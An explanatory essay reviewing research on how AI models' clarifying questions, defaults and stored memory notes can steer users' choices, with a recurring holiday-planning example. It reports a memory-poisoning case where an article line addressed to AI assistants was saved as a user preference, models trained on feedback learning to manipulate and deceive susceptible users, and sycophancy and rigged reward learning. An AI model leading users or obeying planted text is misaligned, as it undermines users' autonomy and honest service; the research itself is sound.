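An assistant could try to avoid influencing people by asking fewer questions, but it then has to guess what they want, and the natural guess is whatever most people want. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) uses a simple model to work out which users that guess suits.

In the model, an assistant has to settle n details, each with two possible answers. Users belong to one of two groups with opposite tastes, and each user departs from their group's taste on any given detail with a small probability. The assistant knows all this but not which group a user is in. It may ask about k of the details before guessing the rest, and the result is worth

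U = n − k − B

to the user, where B is the number of wrong guesses. Each question costs the user as much as one wrong guess.

Suppose a city trip has ten details, each with a cheaper and a more expensive option. Nine users in ten belong to a group that prefers the more expensive option 95% of the time, and the rest belong to a group that prefers the cheaper one 95% of the time. If the assistant asks nothing, its best guess is the more expensive option for every detail. That scores 9.5 on average for the larger group and 0.5 for the smaller one, or 8.6 overall. If it asks one question and follows the answer for everything else, both groups score about 8.1. The question greatly raises the smaller group's score and modestly lowers the larger group's, but it also lowers the overall average, so an assistant designed to maximise that average wouldn't ask it.

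The conclusion depends heavily on the penalty for asking a question. If the penalty is 0.3 of that for a wrong guess, instead of equal to it, asking raises the average to about 8.8, and the assistant should ask. Park and colleagues used that lower penalty when they tested the idea on 5,000 people's real rankings of ten kinds of sushi. A program learned whether each person liked some of the kinds, counting their top two as liked, and guessed the rest. Asking four questions gave the best average. As the researchers gave more weight to the people the guesses served worst, the best number of questions rose to nine, and then to all ten.

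The model assumes that everyone finds questions equally tiresome, that the assistant knows how common each taste is, and that every answer reports a settled preference. But someone who has never visited the city may construct an answer on the spot, which the assistant would then extend to nine other details. The main point still holds without these assumptions. An assistant that doesn't ask has still set a default, which is likely to be bad for people with unusual tastes.

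There is some evidence that language models do guess this way. In *The Basic B**** Effect*, Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o pairs of Facebook pages and asked which one a particular person should follow. Each of the 1,000 people already followed both pages in every pair, so neither answer was wrong. Over 50 pairs per person, the model picked the more popular page more often than chance. The effect was small (d = 0.21), and smaller still (d = 0.08) when the model had a profile of the person. But with the profile, its choices covered a narrower range of topics.

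In a second study, 348 people chose films, books or podcasts for themselves. A model that knew nothing about them chose much more popular titles than they did. When given a summary drawn from their ChatGPT history, the model chose less popular titles than they did, so a profile can also overcorrect. The model again chose from a narrower range with a profile than without one.

### What the assistant remembers

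Many assistants keep notes about their users and use those notes in later conversations. A note works as a default that the user may have set months ago while talking about something else, or may never have set.

Cahyono (2026) tested how five inexpensive models use remembered notes about a user in *Remembered as Brief*. Of the test's 100 everyday questions, 20 are choices that depend on the user's own priorities, such as which of two kinds of life insurance to buy. Cahyono changed only what the model remembered about the user, then counted how often it picked an option without explaining the trade-off. Two other models judged the answers, and both had to agree.

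With neutral notes, the models picked for the user in 0% to 3% of answers. In one variation, the notes said the user preferred short, simple answers. In another, the model wrote its own notes after the user asked it to summarise a news article containing a line addressed to AI assistants. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V4 Pro always saved that line as the user's preference, typically as a wish for very short answers without warnings.

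| Model | Picked for the user, stated preference for short answers | Picked for the user, preference planted by the article |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 38% | 80% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 10% | 38% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 15% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3% | 0% |

In one of these answers, Gemini told someone deciding how to get to Edinburgh with two young children to take the train, because it was better for their carbon footprint and usually easier. The user may have cared more about price or travel time. A model can treat a preference for short answers as permission to decide for the user, who only asked for fewer words.

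Each percentage comes from only 40 answers, so the smaller differences between models mean little, but the gap between 95% and 0% is large enough to matter. Claude Haiku 5.5 never saved the planted preference, and GPT-6 Luna seldom saved anything like it, which suggests that developers can prevent models from saving such preferences.

The models also wrote notes from passing remarks. In one variation, a user getting help with something like a dinner menu mentioned being anxious and hopeless with numbers. The models recorded this as a trait in 78% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

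Cahyono also counted how often answers to all 100 questions left out something important, such as the danger of carbon monoxide when a user asks where to put a generator. Under the stated preference for short answers, 78% to 96% of the answers with such a gap gave no sign of it. Instructing the models to admit in one line that they had left details out helped, but much of the information was still missing. Having the model list the essential points before it saw the profile, and then write a short answer that included them, helped more. This also made models less likely to choose for the user. In a version where the notes described an anxious user who liked brevity and the user asked for a simple answer, the rate at which DeepSeek chose for the user fell from 60% to 15%, and Claude Haiku's fell from 40% to zero.

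It is unclear how much these gaps harm anyone. When GPT-6 Luna played the user and described its next steps, its plans were about equally sound in nearly every variation, perhaps because the model already had the information the answers left out. Cahyono didn't test human readers, who may know less.

### A lean towards what already exists

People also tend to prefer the current state to a change, whatever the current state is. Psychologists call this status quo bias, and it overlaps with the idea that people treat a default as already theirs. It can affect people even when they have to give an answer and keeping the existing option saves no effort.

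Pilli and Nallur (2025), in *The Influence of Prior Discourse on Conversational Agent-Driven Decision-Making*, tested whether people favour an existing arrangement in chatbot conversations like those in their later framing experiments. Their 756 participants chose between two ways of dividing a road-safety budget, two investments or two teaching jobs. For some, one of the options was the existing arrangement. After an easy conversation, 39% chose a 60/40 split of the budget when it was already in place, compared with 10% when the existing split was even. The existing arrangement made no clear difference to the other two choices. About three-quarters of people picked the safer investment whether or not they already held it.

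After a tiring conversation, people favored the existing option slightly more in all three cases, but only the budget effect was statistically significant. Each group had about 40 people, so increases this small could easily be due to chance.

Chatbots also favor the status quo when they give advice. According to the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026), researchers there sent nearly 55,000 prompts about cars, recipes, home heating and climate policy to 11 language models. When asked whether to go ahead with a plan, the models answered yes 70% of the time if it was already in place and 34% if it was new. Some of that gap may be sensible, because abandoning a plan has drawbacks too. Their advice on cars is harder to defend. They recommended electric vehicles more often to users in Norway than to users in Canada, but in both countries less often than people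 there were already buying them.

Moral advice shows a similar pattern. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes research in which language models were more likely than people to endorse doing nothing, even when acting might help more people. The models also leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could change the advice.

A user who asks whether to try somewhere new this September or return to their usual resort may therefore encounter the same bias twice, in their own attachment to the resort and in the assistant's advice. Seth Wynes, one of the Waterloo researchers, suggests asking the chatbot to make the case for doing something new. This helps only people who already suspect the first answer favored the familiar option.

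## What answering does to the person who answers

The wording, options and defaults in a question can shape a user's answer, and giving that answer may then change what they do, what they think about the subject, or how carefully they check what the assistant gives them next. The evidence for these effects varies in quality, and only the research on checking used an assistant that asked clarifying questions.

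### Asking people what they will do

Morwitz, Johnson and Schmittlein (1993) found in *Does Measuring Intent Change Behavior* that households asked in a survey whether they planned to buy a car were over a third more likely to buy one in the following months than households that weren't asked. Few households buy a car in any half-year, so the increase was only about one extra buyer per hundred. Psychologists call a change like this the question-behaviour effect.

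A question can favour one option without naming any. Fitzsimons and Morwitz (1996), in *The Effect of Measuring Intent on Brand-Level Purchase Behavior*, found that after answering a question about their buying plans, car owners were more likely to buy their current brand again and first-time buyers were more likely to choose a big brand. The question probably brought a familiar brand to mind. Similarly, "Are you planning a holiday this September?" might remind someone of last year's resort.

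*The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) combined 116 tests and found an average effect on later behaviour of d = 0.24. In one study it describes, 26% of students who had stated their exercise intentions reported exercising two months later, compared with 14% of those who had not. Effects were larger for easy and socially approved behaviours, and among students.

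Researchers have offered several explanations. The question may remind people of an attitude they already hold, or make them uncomfortable about falling short of what they said. Imagining an action may also make it feel more likely. Wood and colleagues found little support for any of these explanations.

Later evidence suggests that the effect is smaller still. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) combined 43 randomised trials with more than 100,000 people and found an average effect of 0.06. The average was −0.02, indistinguishable from zero, in the six preregistered trials and 0.09 in the other 37. There were also signs that studies finding no effect had gone unpublished. In a commentary on Wood and colleagues' review, Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016) had already called the case for using questions to improve public health "currently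 limited".

A question from a holiday planner will therefore probably have very little effect on what a user does unaided. But an assistant books the holiday for the user, so the answer can determine what gets booked even if it doesn't change the user's own behaviour.

### Defending an answer you didn't give

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenter handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In some rounds he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. People noticed about 13% of these swaps at the time. In the other cases they explained a choice they hadn't made, and some cited a detail, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. Johansson and Hall call this choice blindness.

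Choice blindness can also change opinions. In a 2018 paper, Thomas Strandberg, Hall, Johansson and colleagues asked 140 people about political issues, secretly reversed some of their answers and asked them to confirm the result. Participants corrected only about half of the reversals. When they rated the same issues again a week later, their opinions had moved towards the false answers. The shift was considerably larger among those who had also given arguments for the false answers. A second experiment with 232 people gave the same results.

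An assistant can create a similar situation without reversing an answer. When the holiday planner recorded a hesitant yes to an all-inclusive hotel as something the user wants, it made a smaller change than the ones in the experiment, so a user is probably less likely to notice it. If the assistant then asks what they like about all-inclusive hotels, they will easily think of something and may end up believing it. A user who strongly dislikes something about these hotels, such as the buffets, would presumably object.

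### Explaining yourself to an AI interviewer

Giving reasons can also shift people's views when nobody has altered their answers. Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025), in *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys*, asked 2,243 Americans about raising tariffs and about letting undocumented immigrants stay legally if they met certain requirements. People answered on seven-point scales.

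The researchers randomly assigned people to five versions of the survey. In the first, people only answered the two policy questions. In the second, they also typed a reply to a fixed question, "Why do you hold this position on this issue?" In the third, an AI interviewer asked follow-up questions about their reasons after they answered. In the fourth, the AI interview came before the two policy questions, and in the fifth, people had only the interview. After some questions about personality and politics, the first four groups answered the two policy questions again, and the interview-only group answered them for the first time.

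Compared with no follow-up, the AI's questions raised the share of people who changed their answer by 13 percentage points on immigration and 8 on tariffs. The fixed question raised it by 6 points on immigration and 3 on tariffs, though the tariff increase could be chance. When answers changed, they tended to move away from the middle of the scale. After the AI follow-up, the average answer was 0.064 steps further from the middle on immigration, equivalent to about six people in a hundred each moving one step, and 0.045 steps further on tariffs.

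The fixed "why" question produced similar shifts of 0.057 and 0.024, though neither was clearly distinguishable from zero. The polarisation may therefore come from explaining oneself, regardless of who asks. When the AI interview came before the scales, people's first answers on immigration were about a third of a step more supportive than in the other groups, while answers on tariffs didn't differ.

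Leading questions don't seem to be responsible. The interviewer was instructed not to ask them, and a language model that reviewed the transcripts found the interviewer pushing back against opinions in only about 5% of interviews. Many of those cases were only requests for examples. On Zaller's account of opinions, people would have drawn partly on the reasons they had just typed when they answered again. An assistant that asks "What appeals to you about the beach?" would add considerations on one side in the same way.

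### Words that the assistant supplies

Sometimes the assistant supplies the reasons as well. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others saw suggested sentences from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model that the researchers had told to argue for one side. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who wrote with the favourable version agreed that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone (d = 0.22). The critical version had a similar effect in the other direction.

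Few people noticed the slant. Even among those whose view the model contradicted, more than half thought its suggestions were balanced and reasonable.

In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues found the same kind of shift in two experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included standardised testing and the death penalty, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that telling participants about the bias, before or after they wrote, didn't reduce its influence. In older experiments, a similar warning did weaken the effect of intention questions, so people may find it harder to discount words they have already adopted as their own.

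In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens by replaying 19 writers' sessions to them and asking what they had been thinking. When the writers paused to plan a sentence, a suggestion would appear, and they would stop planning and check whether they agreed with it. One had meant to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". The writers felt in control throughout because they could always delete the text.

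Bhat and colleagues also reanalysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. People who saw suggestions on a topic were much more likely to write about it, including in sentences they typed themselves. Some of that link probably arose because the model continued whatever the writer had begun.

A user who reads a row of ready-written answers is in a similar position to these writers. The user looks for an answer they don't disagree with, and the assistant's phrase becomes their stated wish. But the models in these experiments were one-sided by design, and clicking a button takes less involvement than writing a paragraph. None of the experiments tested whether clicking an answer also changes opinions.

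### A month of conversations

Preferences can also shift with what people get used to. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial, run with OpenAI, in which people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. Before and after the 28 days, the 981 people in the final analysis indicated whether they would choose an AI, and whether they would choose a human, to talk about personal matters. They could choose both.

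| Conversations | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal topics | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Any topic | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal topics | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the group with non-personal topics serves as the comparison, and its preferences hardly changed. The comparison is weakened because the groups already differed by as much as 11 points at the start, more than random assignment would usually produce. Well over half of the 2,539 people who enrolled dropped out or didn't meet the study's requirements, and different kinds of people may have left each group. Shi and colleagues adjusted for starting preferences, which helps. They measured only what people said they would choose, not whom they actually confided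 in.

People became more likely to choose AI when ChatGPT had more often validated their feelings or expressed affection. How often it asked for personal information did not predict this choice. These are correlations, but they suggest that warm replies may matter more than requests for personal information.

Two shorter experiments in the same paper randomly assigned people to talk about an emotional experience with either an AI or another participant, regardless of which they had asked for. After five minutes, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. Talking to an AI also made people who had originally asked for a human more willing to choose an AI.

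### Checking less after being asked

In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, clarifying questions made people more willing to accept the assistant's replies unchanged. The researchers had deliberately put mistakes in two of every three replies.

Each task listed three requirements on the screen, such as having a smart lock installed within a week. Each requirement went with a preference the task left open, such as whether to install the lock oneself or hire someone. The assistant asked about two of the three preferences and followed the answers in its reply. A flawed reply could recommend a lock that the person could install themselves, as they wanted, but that took two weeks to arrive. Participants could catch the mistake by comparing the reply with the requirements listed beside it.

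| Replies accepted unchanged | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions spent an average of 55 seconds reading each reply, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They were also more satisfied, but didn't trust the assistant more in general.

The questions made people more willing to accept both correct and flawed replies, but no worse at telling them apart. The gap between the acceptance rates for correct and flawed replies was 22 points without questions and 24 with them. Whether the greater willingness to accept replies is a problem depends on how often the assistant is right. If nine replies in ten were correct, increases of this size would mean that people accepted about 14 more correct replies and one more flawed one per hundred. That one flawed reply may still outweigh the others for the user if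 it is, for example, a non-refundable booking for the wrong week.

The additional mistakes were mostly on matters the assistant had asked about. Among people who had answered questions, 60% accepted a reply whose flaw was on such a matter and 43% accepted one whose flaw was elsewhere, which is close to the 39% in the group that answered no questions. People pointed out 23% of the flaws on matters the questions had covered, compared with 37% of other flaws.

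Zheng and colleagues suggest two explanations. People may have felt that the installation was settled once they had discussed it, or they may have looked less closely at a paragraph because it matched what they had just chosen. The paragraphs on matters the assistant hadn't asked about used one of the two options at random, so they were more likely to suit the person badly and be checked again.

The design can't separate these explanations, because everyone who answered questions also got a tailored reply. Separating them would take two more groups, one that answered questions and got a reply that ignored the answers, and one that got a tailored reply based on a form filled in a week earlier. The decisions were also imaginary, and people may check more when they are spending their own money.

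### How an answer comes to look right

Suppose a user with no settled preference picks the beach because the question called it relaxing. The assistant writes "prefers beach holidays" in its notes and shows them beach resorts. Having just answered questions, the user skims the suggestions and takes the first good one. The week is pleasant, and they give the assistant five stars.

The next summer, the assistant asks, "Another beach holiday?" The user says yes, partly because they enjoyed the last one and partly to avoid having to think of something else. By the third year, the assistant has a record of three beach holidays, all rated highly, and the user would probably describe themselves as a beach person.

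Most of that record is weak evidence. In the second and third years the assistant showed only beach resorts, so the user's choices in those years don't show whether they prefer beaches to mountains. The record would look the same whether the user had always loved the beach, had grown to love it, or would have been happier walking. It is quite possible that the user grew to love the beach, given that five minutes with an AI changed whom people wanted to talk to next, and such a change may not be bad.

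People can pick up an AI's errors in a similar way. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their answer about a third of the time when the AI disagreed, and their own judgments became more biased. The researchers could check each judgment against a correct answer, which doesn't exist for a choice between two holidays.

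Satisfaction scores don't show whether a question steered people's choices, because people rate the holiday they took. Suppose that out of 100 users, 25 firmly want a beach holiday, 25 firmly want a walking holiday and 50 would enjoy either equally. All of them would rate a holiday they like 8 out of 10. If the question is neutral, the undecided users split evenly and 50 people go to the beach. If the question makes the beach sound relaxing, 40 of the undecided users choose it and 65 people go. The average rating is 8 in both cases.

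The scores might differ if the undecided users would have slightly preferred walking, rating it 9 out of 10. The neutral question would then average 8.25 and the leading one 8.10. But a company would see that gap only if it ran both versions, and many other things affect ratings more.

In the studies above, satisfaction scores were a poor guide to whether questions had affected people. Austin and colleagues' AI interviews changed people's answers but lowered satisfaction by only about 0.06 on a seven-point scale. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, the group that accepted more mistakes was also more satisfied, scoring 5.3 out of 7 against 4.9. Training an assistant on such scores would therefore do little to discourage it from leading users, and might reward it for doing so.

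A split ballot would reveal the effect of the leading question, with 65 people choosing beach holidays under the leading version and 50 under the other. A company that had only used the leading version would see satisfied customers, most of whom seem to like the beach.

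## Can asking become a way of steering? The argument step by step

The company with the satisfied beach customers never set out to send anyone to the beach. Its assistant just happened to ask a leading question. To conclude that assistants in general would come to ask such questions, and keep asking them, takes a longer argument:

1. People's answers depend partly on how a question is put.
2. The assistant decides how to put it.
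3. Something favours some answers over others.
4. The answer carries through to what the user gets.
5. Users don't notice.

If all five hold, asking moves users towards the favoured answers, even if everyone involved believes the assistant is only finding out what users want. This is steering, whether or not anyone intends it. It is manipulation only if something about how the influence works is objectionable.

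Leading questions could steer users in the way the argument describes but affect few of them. Suppose half of users have no settled view on some detail, a leading question changes the answers of three in ten of those users, and eight in ten of the people whose answers changed end up with what they said. The question then changes the outcome for 12% of users (0.5 × 0.3 × 0.8). But an assistant that asks ten questions about a trip has ten chances to change an outcome.

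### Who follows a lead, and who gives it

The first step requires only that some users be unsettled on some matters, so it can hold even though firm preferences hardly move. Someone who has wanted the beach since January will say so whatever adjectives the question contains, and some famous effects of presentation shrank when other researchers repeated the experiments. But clarifying questions tend to be about unsettled matters, because an assistant asks about what the request left out, and people usually mention what they care about most. Converse's interviews fit this, since people who had raised a topic unprompted gave much steadier answers about it. It's only a tendency, because people also leave out what they take for granted, such as needing a room without stairs.

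Chance variation could undo the second step. A model words the same question differently in different conversations. If it calls the beach "relaxing" in one chat and the mountains "refreshing" in another, the biases would cancel out across users, although each question would still have led the user who was asked it.

Leans cancel out only if they are random, and models lean in consistent ways. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs giving their views on political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph from the same person's views, and the person edited it until it reflected their opinion. Readers who didn't know which paragraph was which rated the writers 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident, on a 100-point scale, when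 they read the AI version. No two models produced significant distortions in opposite directions on any of the 29 measures. A model's quirks affect everyone who uses it, not just the people one human interviewer would meet, and switching to a competitor may not help.

### A lean that nobody put there

A model can lean one way by accident, because of what it has learned, or because someone told it to. Zac and Gal, in an article for ProMarket, a site about competition policy, describe an experiment in which 265 people had €15 to spend on an item of clothing from Amazon and kept whatever they didn't spend. Some used ordinary online search, some used ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, and some used a version of ChatGPT that the researchers had told to push more expensive products. People with chatbots spent more, and the instructed version had the largest effect, at over a euro. Their purchases had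 about the same Amazon user ratings as everyone else's, a rough sign that the extra money didn't buy better clothes.

The two ordinary chatbots were not instructed to raise spending. Zac and Gal attribute the increase partly to which products came up. Amazon's search tends to put best sellers first, while the chatbots drew attention to established brands, which often cost more. An assistant's questions could also favor well-known options. If a model has been trained on far more text about big resort chains than about family guesthouses, it will tend to include the chains when it writes a list of options.

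An accidental lean toward well-known brands or popular beaches may be harmless, since these suit plenty of people. It also stays the same when users resist, and a developer who measures it can correct it.

### What ratings reward

A lean that comes from training is different, because training strengthens whatever earns a good score. Suppose half of an assistant's users lean towards an independent trip and half towards a package holiday. If the assistant asks a neutral question, each user's answer faithfully reflects their leaning. In information theory, such an answer carries one bit of information, because the two leanings are equally likely.

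Now suppose the assistant asks a leading question instead, such as "Would you like everything taken care of, or would you rather arrange it all yourself?", and this turns 60% of the independent-leaners. Then 80% of users say "package", and the answer carries

H(answer) − H(answer | leaning) = 0.722 − 0.485 ≈ 0.24 bit

where H is a measure of uncertainty. The first term is the uncertainty about an answer that comes out as "package" 80% of the time. The second is the average uncertainty that would remain for someone who already knew the user's leaning. In plainer terms, only 62.5% of the people who say "package" leaned that way beforehand (50 out of 80).

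Suppose also that users rate package holidays 4.6 out of 5 on average and independent trips 4.0, perhaps because less goes wrong on a package. The average rating is then 4.30 after the neutral question and 0.8 × 4.6 + 0.2 × 4.0 = 4.48 after the leading one. A questioner seeking high ratings would therefore ask the leading question, even though the neutral one gives more information. The difference of 0.18 is small, but if individual ratings typically vary by about a star, roughly 500 rated trips for each version would be enough to detect it, and a large company has far more.

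These figures assume that users swayed by the question rate their package as highly as people who wanted one all along. The conclusion still holds if they rate it somewhat lower. If their average rating is r, the overall average is 3.1 + 0.3r, which exceeds 4.30 whenever r is above 4.0, the rating they would have given a trip of their own. If r is below 4.0, leading lowers the company's average rating, and training on ratings would discourage it.

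If people would give the package 4.2 stars and their own trip 4.0, that shows the question left them better off only if a star means the same thing for both. A 4 may leave out part of what a trip is worth to someone who missed the last bus in the Pyrenees, walked to the next village in the dark and still tells the story ten years later.

If only ratings counted, and everyone really did rate packages at 4.6, the assistant would do even better to book packages for everybody without asking. But users expect a say. In this example, the assistant learns very little from the leading question, which mainly serves to get the user's agreement.

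### Choosing which parent to ask

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies the general problem of systems that learn their goal while pursuing it. Its running example is a child who will become a banker or a doctor, whichever a parent recommends. Becoming a banker brings reward more easily, 10 points compared with 1 for becoming a doctor. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", asking teaches the child nothing, and the child chooses a career by choosing which parent to ask.

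In the holiday example, three users in ten are like those two parents. They would say "independent" to the neutral question and "package" to the leading one, so the wording determines which holiday they get. Five in ten would say "package" to both questions, and two in ten would say "independent" to both.

Armstrong and colleagues describe a learning process by the probability P(R | h) that it gives to each reward function R, a rule for scoring outcomes, after a complete record h of what the system did and observed. Let π be a way of behaving, such as always using the leading wording. The average goal that the system ends up with is then

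e(π) = Σ_h P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h) R

The process is unriggable if this average is the same for every π, from any point in the interaction onwards, and riggable otherwise. The holiday assistant's learning process is riggable because the neutral question produces an even mix of the package and independent goals, while the leading one produces an 80/20 mix.

A stricter condition is that the process be uninfluenceable, meaning the goal depends only on facts about the world that the system's behaviour can't change. If the parents always agree, the child who asks either of them just learns which answer is right.

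A process can be unriggable and still influenceable. Suppose each parent is independently equally likely to name either career. The chance of "banker" is then one half whichever parent the child asks, but if the parents disagree, the choice of parent still determines the career. A clumsy question is similar if it turns as many beach lovers towards walking as walkers towards the beach. A split ballot would miss this because the totals wouldn't change.

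Armstrong and colleagues also trained simple agents on a small grid, where an agent could walk to a parent to ask, then walk to a pile of money or a stethoscope, losing 0.1 points per step. When the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the agent learned to visit the mother even though it could already predict her answer, because only her actually giving it would fix the goal. The detour earned it 9.5 points, compared with 9.9 for going straight to the money. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent learned to ask neither. Its goal stayed formally undecided, it took the money, and its own scoring gave it 4.9 points, although it had scored −0.1 by the goal that both parents would have named.

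An assistant can show both habits. It can ask "So you'd like somewhere quiet?" when the user is almost certain to say yes, and it can silently make an assumption when the user's answer would be inconvenient. The agents above knew the odds and planned around them, but a chatbot could develop the same habits without doing so, because its training could strengthen whichever wordings earned good ratings.

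The paper's remedy is to have the system act on the answer it would have received under a fixed policy that it doesn't control, which in the grid was "ask the mother". An assistant would act on what the user would have said to some reference question, however it phrased its own question. Whoever writes the reference question then chooses the wording that matters, and the assistant has to work out an answer the user never gave. For the three users in ten, someone still has to decide that the neutral wording is the one that counts.

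### Which version of the user counts

So far the leading question has only produced a misleading report of what the user wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) addresses the harder case, in which the system changes what the person wants. In its model, a person's reward function is R_θ, where θ is their state of mind, and the system's actions can change θ.

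Carroll and colleagues give the example of a system that can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob initially scores this at −100, but once the system has turned him into a believer, he scores it at +100. Over three rounds the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, which is higher than the total for leaving him alone. A system that maximizes the sum of the scores Bob gives at each moment will therefore convert him, although he would have refused at the start. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks add up scores in roughly this way.

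Whether leading the user raises the system's score also depends on how far ahead the system looks. Suppose a converted traveller rates their first package 3.0, still wishing they had gone alone, then gets used to packages and rates each later one 4.6. An assistant trained on the ratings of single trips would score lower by leading, 3.0 against 4.0, but over three years it would score higher, 12.2 against 12.0. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for a person who can change once and not change back. If the long-run average score after the change is higher than anything the system could achieve without it, changing the person gives a higher total score once the horizon is long enough. A system that looks only one step ahead can still have an incentive to influence people, because some influence, such as clickbait, raises the score immediately and lowers it later.

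They then compare eight objectives that a designer might choose, which differ in which of the person's states of mind is used to judge the outcome. Standard training on human ratings comes close to using only the final one, so it ignores any objection the person would have made earlier. The ratings in the holiday example work like this, because converted users give them after the trip. Using the initial state of mind instead can lock people in. For example, someone who once asked for beaches would keep getting them long after their tastes had changed. The most cautious option is to act only if the person would prefer the result to the system doing nothing, in every state of mind they could reach. In Bob's case, the system would do nothing.

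All eight objectives either permit influence that seems wrong or can be too cautious to be useful. Questions make the cautious objectives harder to apply, because these objectives need a baseline in which the system does nothing. An assistant that asks nothing still leaves a default in place, and a user with no view yet has no original preference to protect. Carroll and colleagues admit that the baseline can be hard to define, but they are cautiously optimistic because people manage to help each other acceptably without any theory of whose preferences count when preferences change.

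### Whether ratings reward leading in practice

In 2024 experiments by Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues, language models trained on feedback from simulated users learned to manipulate and deceive them to get positive feedback. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, the models learned to identify them and behaved well with the rest. In 2025, in a milder case from a real product, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users too much. It later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks had probably contributed. Neither case involved leading questions.

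The best evidence on the other side comes from Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest some money or how much to give to another person. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or chatted with an AI first. The chatbot was sycophantic, raising 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had expected such chats to push people further toward their initial leaning. Instead, the gap between people who leaned opposite ways shrank by 0.22 standard deviations.

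A version instructed to be even more sycophantic shrank the gap less, but didn't widen it compared with no chat. Participants found this version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. If users tire of flattery, a company that wants their approval has a reason to stop adding it. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already be close to the amount of flattery people like best.

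The result is weaker evidence about leading questions, because a loaded adjective is harder to spot than heavy flattery. Steering people towards a single answer would also shrink the gap. Before the leading question in the holiday example, 100% of package-leaners and none of the independent-leaners would say "package". Afterwards the figures are 100% and 60%, so the gap narrows from 100 points to 40. Conlon and Schwardmann have good reason to think that their chatbot mostly informed people, because accuracy rose by 0.12 standard deviations in the tasks that had right answers. In tasks that depended on taste, people became more confident in their choices, which would happen whether the chatbot was informing or steering them.

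A later experiment by Röttger and colleagues tested how users' approval changes when a model distorts their views less. They trained two smaller models to predict how extreme a paragraph would make its writer seem, had the AI write several versions, and kept the one predicted to be closest to the writer's own text. This reduced the exaggeration of people's views from 7.4 points to 3.4, but writers also preferred the AI's paragraph to their own less often, in 48.8% of cases instead of 58.9%.

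Writers hadn't wanted to seem more extreme. When the researchers asked them directly, they rated that distortion only 35 out of 100 for acceptability. But the more faithful paragraphs also made them seem less confident, clear and knowledgeable, and they had liked seeming to have those qualities. Users can therefore reward a distortion they dislike when it comes with something they like.

This was political writing, and the writers judged a paragraph, not the consequences of acting on it. But something similar could happen when an assistant reads back a user's wishes. "You want a relaxing, all-inclusive week by the sea" reads better than "You picked the beach from three options and said that all-inclusive would probably be easiest." If users rate the first summary higher, training will favour it, even though it overstates what they said.

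### Questions with a sponsor

A company can also have a direct interest in the answer. Perplexity, an AI search company, began experimenting with adverts in 2024, and Microsoft's Copilot, Google's AI Mode and Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus followed, according to Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* On 16 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would soon test adverts in the free version of ChatGPT. Users can recognise an advert beside an answer, but a commission on bookings could influence the questions an assistant asks, where there is nothing obvious to label.

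Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, describe how this might happen. Someone asks a chatbot for ideas for a weekend nearby. The chatbot replies, perhaps truthfully, that the weather is unpredictable and that better destinations are a short flight away. Once the person is interested, it sends them to a travel agent it has a deal with.

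In one experiment, people chose between two products after talking to a shopping assistant built on GPT-4. The researchers had told it to ask about the person's preferences and subtly push one product, without lying. They estimated that about 36% of participants would have chosen differently if the assistant had pushed the other product. The purchases were hypothetical. The assistant both asked questions and argued for one product, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from the questions.

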